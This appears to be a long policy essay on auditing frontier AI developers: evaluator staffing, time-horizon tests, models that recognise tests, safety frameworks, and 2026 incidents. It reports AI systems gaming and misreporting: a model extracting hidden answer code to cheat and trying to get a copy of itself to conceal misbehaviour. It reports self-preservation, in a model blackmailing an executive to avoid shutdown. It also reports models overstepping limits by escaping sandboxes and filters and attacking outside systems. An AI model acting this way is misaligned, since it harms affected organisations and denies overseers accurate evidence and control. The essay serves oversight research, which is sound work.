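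This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem. A field with enough staff could test several models at once. If a new model closely resembled the last one, evaluators could concentrate on the differences, but they would need the developer to tell them what had changed. Evaluators also have little power to insist on more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should specify how extensive evaluations must be.

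Some models get no such evaluation. By August, METR had not published its standard measurement for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it warned that it could not promise to cover every important release.

### Models at work before their release

Even a long review before release would start too late to address the dangers of internal use. A developer's staff can use a new model as soon as it works, often with more computing power and fewer restrictions than customers get. Before any outsider has seen the model, it may help write the code for its successor.

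OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed 23% without human help in March and 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them.

Outsiders can also misjudge how fast a company is moving if they ignore its internal models. In a document published with its model Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put its acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's later estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

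Starting the review at first internal use would overwhelm the evaluators, because developers produce many trial versions during training and would have to submit each one. A more workable rule might require a review before a company gives a model access to its code, its training systems or the internet, and again whenever it greatly expands that access.

### How many people watch each company

The table gives public figures from 2024 and 2025 for some of the main overseers, with the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, as an example of a mature one. Most of the AI organisations have probably grown since.

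| Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | A small non-profit | $17 million from one group of donors |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A small unit in a standards agency | $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | €46.5 million at launch |
| OpenAI | About 3,000 in mid-2025 | Billions of dollars a year |
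| NRC | About 2,900 | About $950 million a year |

If we count Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as the frontier developers, the UK institute had about 20 technical staff per company and the EU AI Office had about 25 staff per company. The NRC had about 31 staff for each of the 94 US power reactors. The UK and EU ratios look respectable by comparison.

Many of the EU AI Office's staff work on other things, such as helping European companies adopt AI. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to enter a developer's offices or demand its records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has both rights over reactors, though some of its staff oversee hospitals and other users of radioactive material. Reactors also change slowly, so an inspector's knowledge of a plant remains useful for years, whereas an AI evaluator may have to learn a new system every few months.

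A headcount also leaves out computing power. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. At that rate, 250 working days would come to $600,000. The $10 million that Congress gave the American institute in 2024 would pay for the same usage by fewer than 17 researchers, with nothing left for salaries. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but an outside evaluator might have to, unless the company gives it free access.

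METR has six people working inside Anthropic. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. His company sells security services, but he is right about the volume of work. Six people could still investigate one question well, such as whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch an agent that tried to copy a model's weights, but they could not check everything else at the same time.

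### What nine auditing regimes suggest

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, which covered civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power networks and government contractors. The online platforms regime was from the EU and the others were from the United States.

Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were uncertain, an accident could hurt many outsiders, the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, and a few companies dominated the market. Frontier AI fits this description well. Stein and colleagues therefore want government staff directly involved in tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could handle many of the reviews of company management and security, and many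 of the tests that need only a model's answers.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction needs hundreds of public employees for auditing. If that is right, the institutes in the table are probably too small, but it is hard to say by how much, because the researchers call their capacity estimates rough and didn't measure whether the nine regimes worked. Even a large regulator can miss serious problems, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

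### When a model outgrows the test

More staff would not help much if the tests stopped working. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take, then has an AI attempt the same tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is roughly 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). Here h is the horizon, the task length in hours at which the chance of success is one half, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

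A test suite is saturated when the best models pass most of its hardest tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 64 hours if b is 1 and 256 hours if b is 0.5, where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Evaluators cannot tell from these tasks which value is right, because none is long enough for the model to fail half the time. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it was using this summer. The tasks behind its original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

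Cheating can make the result even less certain. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
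| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding faults in the test. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

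The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared. That judgement is sensible, but it relied on the developer's information where METR's own test had failed.

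METR has since extended its tests. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

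At that rate, a suite with tasks ten times as long would stay useful for only about another year. Longer tasks are also harder to build. To get a reliable average of how long people take on a month-long task, METR would have to pay several people for a month each, or else rely on an expert's guess.

The models did much worse where the task required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. This is somewhat reassuring about how soon AI could do research alone, but people have to score open-ended work, so testing is slower and the results are easier to dispute.

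Tests like these may also overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks with automatic scoring are much tidier than actual research. OpenAI's figures support him, since its agents still fail slightly more than half the time on real tasks that take people two to four hours. The two measurements use different tasks and different ways of judging success, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But a law that imposed a duty once a model could do "a week of research" might already apply under one measure and be far from applying under the other.

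### When a model recognises the test

Another problem with behavioural tests is that the model may detect them. Signs of a test may include a conveniently placed password, an implausibly dramatic email or a computer network with nobody else on it. If developers reward good behaviour in such scenarios during training, a model may learn to behave well only when these signs are present. It would then pass the test and behave differently in use. A habit picked up in training would be enough to cause this, even if the model had no secret plan.

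In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it learned that an executive wanted to shut it down and was having an affair. They told the model to consider whether it was in a test. It tried to blackmail the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

The researchers did not control what the model believed, so the runs may have differed in other ways, and what a model writes about its beliefs may be inaccurate. But an eightfold difference is hard to dismiss, and an evaluator who saw only the runs where the model suspected a test would have greatly underestimated the danger.

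METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about its test environment. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models' awareness of their situation is making it hard to evaluate how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more hopeful about current models. He thinks there is fairly strong evidence that they don't cheat in pursuit of goals beyond the task at hand, but he says it is very difficult to apply test results to other settings.

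METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating, it would probably have caught worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaves less, it will be hard to tell whether training made it more honest or taught it to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported that Sol once tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

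A passed test may do little to show whether a model is honest or hiding its misbehaviour. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new model is honest and a 20% chance that it hides its misbehaviour. If an honest model passes the test 99% of the time and a deceptive one passes 95% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is honest only from 80% to about 81%. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that fools one will probably fool the others.

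Evaluators can learn more from how the developer trained the model. METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol to make its written reasoning look harmless, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. An outsider with ten days of remote access can't confirm that a company avoided such training. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the company's systems. Without that access, the public depends on the developer's staff to refuse training that would make the model look safer than it is.

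### Evidence before verification

Cotra thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature, partly because she considers their claims about loss of control too imprecise to verify. An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough that it could be shown false. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, for example, says that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". An evaluator could agree or disagree, but no single measurement would disprove the statement. It would be easier to check a claim that the company's monitors had reviewed every action its agents took in October and had caught 95 of 100 harmful actions that staff had planted as a test.

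Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence first, as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the danger, looking for creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She sees three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's methods, which is socially and legally difficult to do in private. Scientists without a financial interest in faster AI could help set standards. And readers could tell which evaluators were good, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

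METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides this work into three main questions. The first is what a company's internal incidents reveal and whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. The second is whether the company's agents could get away with serious harm, and the third is how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

One could object that governments often regulate before the science is settled. In 1938, long before modern clinical trials were routine, Congress required drug companies to show that their products were safe, which gave the companies a reason to develop better tests. Cotra still thinks the AI industry will probably need shared standards, enforced internationally, and that companies should slow down on their own in the meantime.

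Her argument also applies less to some risks than to others. An inspector can already check whether a company's biological filters are running or whether its test network is isolated from the internet. A regulator could require audits of such safeguards now, while investigators work out how to measure loss of control. But the regulator should not accept a clean audit of a company's filters as evidence that its models won't escape human control.

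### Ways to catch up

Governments and donors could expand evaluators quickly, because their budgets are tiny by the AI industry's standards. The United States could give its institute ten times the $10 million the institute received in 2024 and still spend far less on it than on the NRC. But hiring fast could worsen the shortage of independent experts. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

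AI tools could help a small team read much more. A person working full time would need about 29 weeks to read the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident at one minute each, while an AI model could read them in hours. METR already uses AI to flag possible cheating in its tests and has people check the flagged cases.

The AI reader may miss what the developer's own AI monitors missed, especially if the same company made both. Evaluators could plant known examples of misconduct in the records and count how many the tool finds. They could also use models from a competing developer. Neither precaution would help if the developer's records were incomplete. METR's results also suggest that people will still have to decide what to look for.

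Continuous access seems the most promising answer to the problem of test validity. An evaluator inside the company can study models before their release and while they do real work, when they have fewer clues that they are being tested. She can also return to a strange result instead of rushing to meet a release date. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told Global Security Mag that METR's access to Anthropic was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access depends on company policy. A careless developer can refuse it, so continuous access would support the third premise only if the law required it.

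A slower pace of development would help with all of these problems. If horizons doubled every seven months instead of every 3.6, a new test suite would last about twice as long, and evaluators would have more time to investigate a model before the next one replaced it. The extra time would help only if governments and evaluators used it to build better tests and hire more staff.

Voluntary slowing has done little so far to relieve that pressure. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive called for a slower pace, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as the company's first release since that call. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was insincere, because a company can slow some of its work and still release a finished model. But outsiders couldn't tell from release dates alone how fast its research was moving. To enforce an agreement to slow down, evaluators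 would need internal data on computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic showed METR this kind of data but removed most of it from the public report.

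## Evidence on safety culture inside AI developers

Outside evaluators rely on AI developers' staff to keep honest records, answer questions and speak up when something looks wrong. Researchers have graded the companies' written promises, but those grades are a poor guide to how staff behave. Better evidence comes from what the companies did when caution meant giving something up, and from what happened to employees who raised concerns.

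### What the companies promise

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 25% if it offered a few details, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers initially scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

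Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On risk culture, the criterion closest to safety culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security, and xAI got 50% for saying it might survey its staff.

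A separate criterion covered whether employees can speak up. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, both scored 90% because they promised anonymous reporting. (Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped with G42's framework.) Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

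These scores measure documents, so a company with careful staff and a short framework would get a low one. A company can also promise things it doesn't do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them.

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

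The two studies differ sharply on xAI. Its framework scored 75% for letting staff speak up, but the Index's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The studies addressed different questions several months apart, so they could both be right, but a reader relying only on the framework would have thought too highly of the company. The reviewers found a similar gap at Meta. They thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

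The Index still depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The Index also covers evidence only up to 3 June, before the summer's worst incidents.

### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that by June OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

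Anthropic explained its change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification. There is a serious argument for the change, because a careful company that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. But every company can make that argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

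OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless slowed some of their work later that year. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). A month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations, Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

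On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and within five days it had paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

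OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

The August pauses followed public incidents. The shelved release is better evidence of safety culture, because OpenAI's own testers found the problem and the company gave up a product launch. The September pause may also be better evidence, if the escaped agent was the main reason for it. But journalists and politicians were watching OpenAI closely by then, so we can't tell whether the company would have done the same in the spring. No outside evaluator's finding seems to have prompted any of these decisions.

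California's attorney general says the September pause lasted only five days and that OpenAI had resumed the work by 1 October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Five days is probably too short to work out why agents keep trying to get past filters, though it could be enough to repair a filter.

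### The alert in June

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times during internal tests and had made only 27 of the cases public.

According to the lawsuit, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because agents were looking for weaknesses in their test environment. OpenAI's staff thought this was part of the test and let it continue. The system went down on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests three days later. By 9 July the agents were back on the internet, and they then attacked Hugging Face.

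If this account is accurate, the technology worked, but the people did not ask what the alert meant, much as the staff at Davis-Besse explained away their warnings.

The figure of 80 is harder to interpret because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. A high count can therefore be a sign of good monitoring. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it has added safeguards and published technical reports. It also complains that the lawsuit singles out one company for risks the whole industry faces, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026).

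### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had campaigned inside the company to keep chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works, readable. Such reasoning had helped investigators understand the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during that investigation.

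The dismissals resulted from a leak inquiry, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. In September a news site had reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security team suspected the three researchers of leaking information to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

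OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation found a breach that went beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

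The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, although she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem.

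Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its designs, and Yudkowsky considered strong security one of the qualities of a responsible project. Later in October, news broke that an OpenAI engineer had been arrested, accused of hiding a recording device in an executives' conference room.

But the dismissals could discourage staff from reporting problems even if OpenAI was right to make them. Reason's just culture depends on staff knowing which behaviour is acceptable and which is not. If someone whose job was to talk to auditors cannot say which conversation got him fired, his colleagues may tell them as little as possible. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell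 the auditors what's really going on". Both Korbak and Wang have an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published evidence of how common this fear is.

Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it doesn't seem to have done so. By November OpenAI had announced a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and source code, according to Inc. Russia (2026). But access to files doesn't make employees candid. In early October, Reuters reported that one idea under discussion was to have company employees watch embedded evaluators work, which would make a nervous engineer even less likely to speak freely.

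### Warnings, resignations and a letter

Sometimes staff do speak up, but managers are slow to respond. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) recounts that five people told Reuters OpenAI's leaders and board had heard concerns about weak security. Employees had warned for years that too many people could read internal documents and that researchers often changed testing tools without a thorough security check. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

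In August, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to security work, according to one source. If these accounts are right, people at OpenAI noticed the danger and reported it, but the company made this large change only after the attack on Hugging Face. In Reason's terms, it had part of a reporting culture but not enough of a learning culture.

Other employees have left. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, resigned in late September and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days after METR published its report on Hugging Face. He warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

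In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Its catastrophic risk team then lost two leaders in less than a year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Resignations are ambiguous evidence about safety culture. When a safety researcher leaves in protest, we learn that the company employed someone who cared about safety, but it now has one fewer such person. A company that nobody leaves in protest may have a good safety culture, or it may never have hired anyone who would object.

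Over the summer, Wang and other employees of major developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing. The letter may have influenced them, but the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation had also changed the debate by then.

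### Who noticed first

The main incidents of 2026 allow a rough test of whether evaluators could do without willing insiders.

| Incident | Who noticed | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | Anthropic knew by July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, though an OpenAI tool had raised an alert in June | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July |
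| Anthropic's biological weapons filters are off for contractors' chats for eleven months | Anthropic knew by August | Anthropic's August risk report |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites, summer | OpenAI knew by September | OpenAI announced it in September |
| OpenAI's agent gets round an internet filter, 20 September | OpenAI | OpenAI announced it within days |
| Two incidents that OpenAI rated critical | OpenAI, months later | OpenAI announced them in October |

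In five of the six cases, the public learned of the incident from the developer. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) is the source for the delay in the last case, and it reports that the four incidents involved financial, medical and government data. Bonta's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's agents entered a foreign government's databases that held health information, and it lists Australian government websites among the affected systems. A health agency can't warn patients until it knows about a breach, so a delay of months can harm people who have never used the company's products.

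The Hugging Face case is the only one in which an outsider clearly noticed first. Even there, METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's records. They had planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, spread over three visits. According to Reuters, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

METR and Redwood also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But an evaluator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about this, because it would not need an invitation.

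Legal powers don't get outsiders information quickly. Bonta ordered OpenAI to provide information on 30 September. According to his lawsuit, the company replied with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed and did not hand over the documents he wanted. A court may force OpenAI to hand them over, but that could take months.

Some incidents would be almost invisible from outside. When OpenAI's agent contacted another company's chatbot in September, that company may have seen only ordinary questions. An evaluator could have discovered the escape without help only if she had her own access to OpenAI's logs.

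That kind of access might have made a difference in June. An evaluator who received the same alert as OpenAI's staff might also have dismissed it, but she would have had no deadline to meet and no test of her own to protect. Such access could at best partly replace safety culture, since she would still depend on OpenAI's engineers to keep the monitoring tool running even when it became a nuisance.

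The table contains only disclosed incidents. If Bonta's figures are right, about two-thirds of OpenAI's incidents had not become public. Google and Meta don't appear in the table, but that is no reason to assume their agents behaved better.

### Asking the staff

Neither the study of frameworks nor the AI Safety Index surveyed employees about how their workplaces treat danger. A validated survey would be a better measure than either. "Validated" means that researchers have checked that the questions measure the same thing consistently, and that the answers predict something that matters, such as later accidents. For an AI developer, it might ask:

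- Would your manager delay a release because of a result nobody could explain?
- When you last saw a model do something unexpected, did you report it, and what happened next?
- Do you know what you may tell an outside evaluator?
- How often does your team skip a check to meet a deadline?
- What changed after the last serious incident?

An outside body would need to run the survey, keep responses anonymous, and include contractors and people who had recently left. It should also publish the response rate, because the most frightened employees may not answer.

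There are too few frontier developers to compare with one another, but each one has many teams. Researchers could survey safety culture on each team and check whether low-scoring teams had more incidents over the following six months. They would have to count incidents found by automatic monitoring rather than those reported by the teams, because a team with a good safety culture reports more of its own mistakes and would otherwise look worse. Studies in other industries found only a modest link between survey scores and injuries, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the score alone.

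Repeating the survey could also help settle arguments like the one over OpenAI's dismissals. If OpenAI's staff had answered the question about outside evaluators in August and again in November, we would know much more about whether the fear Korbak describes is widespread.
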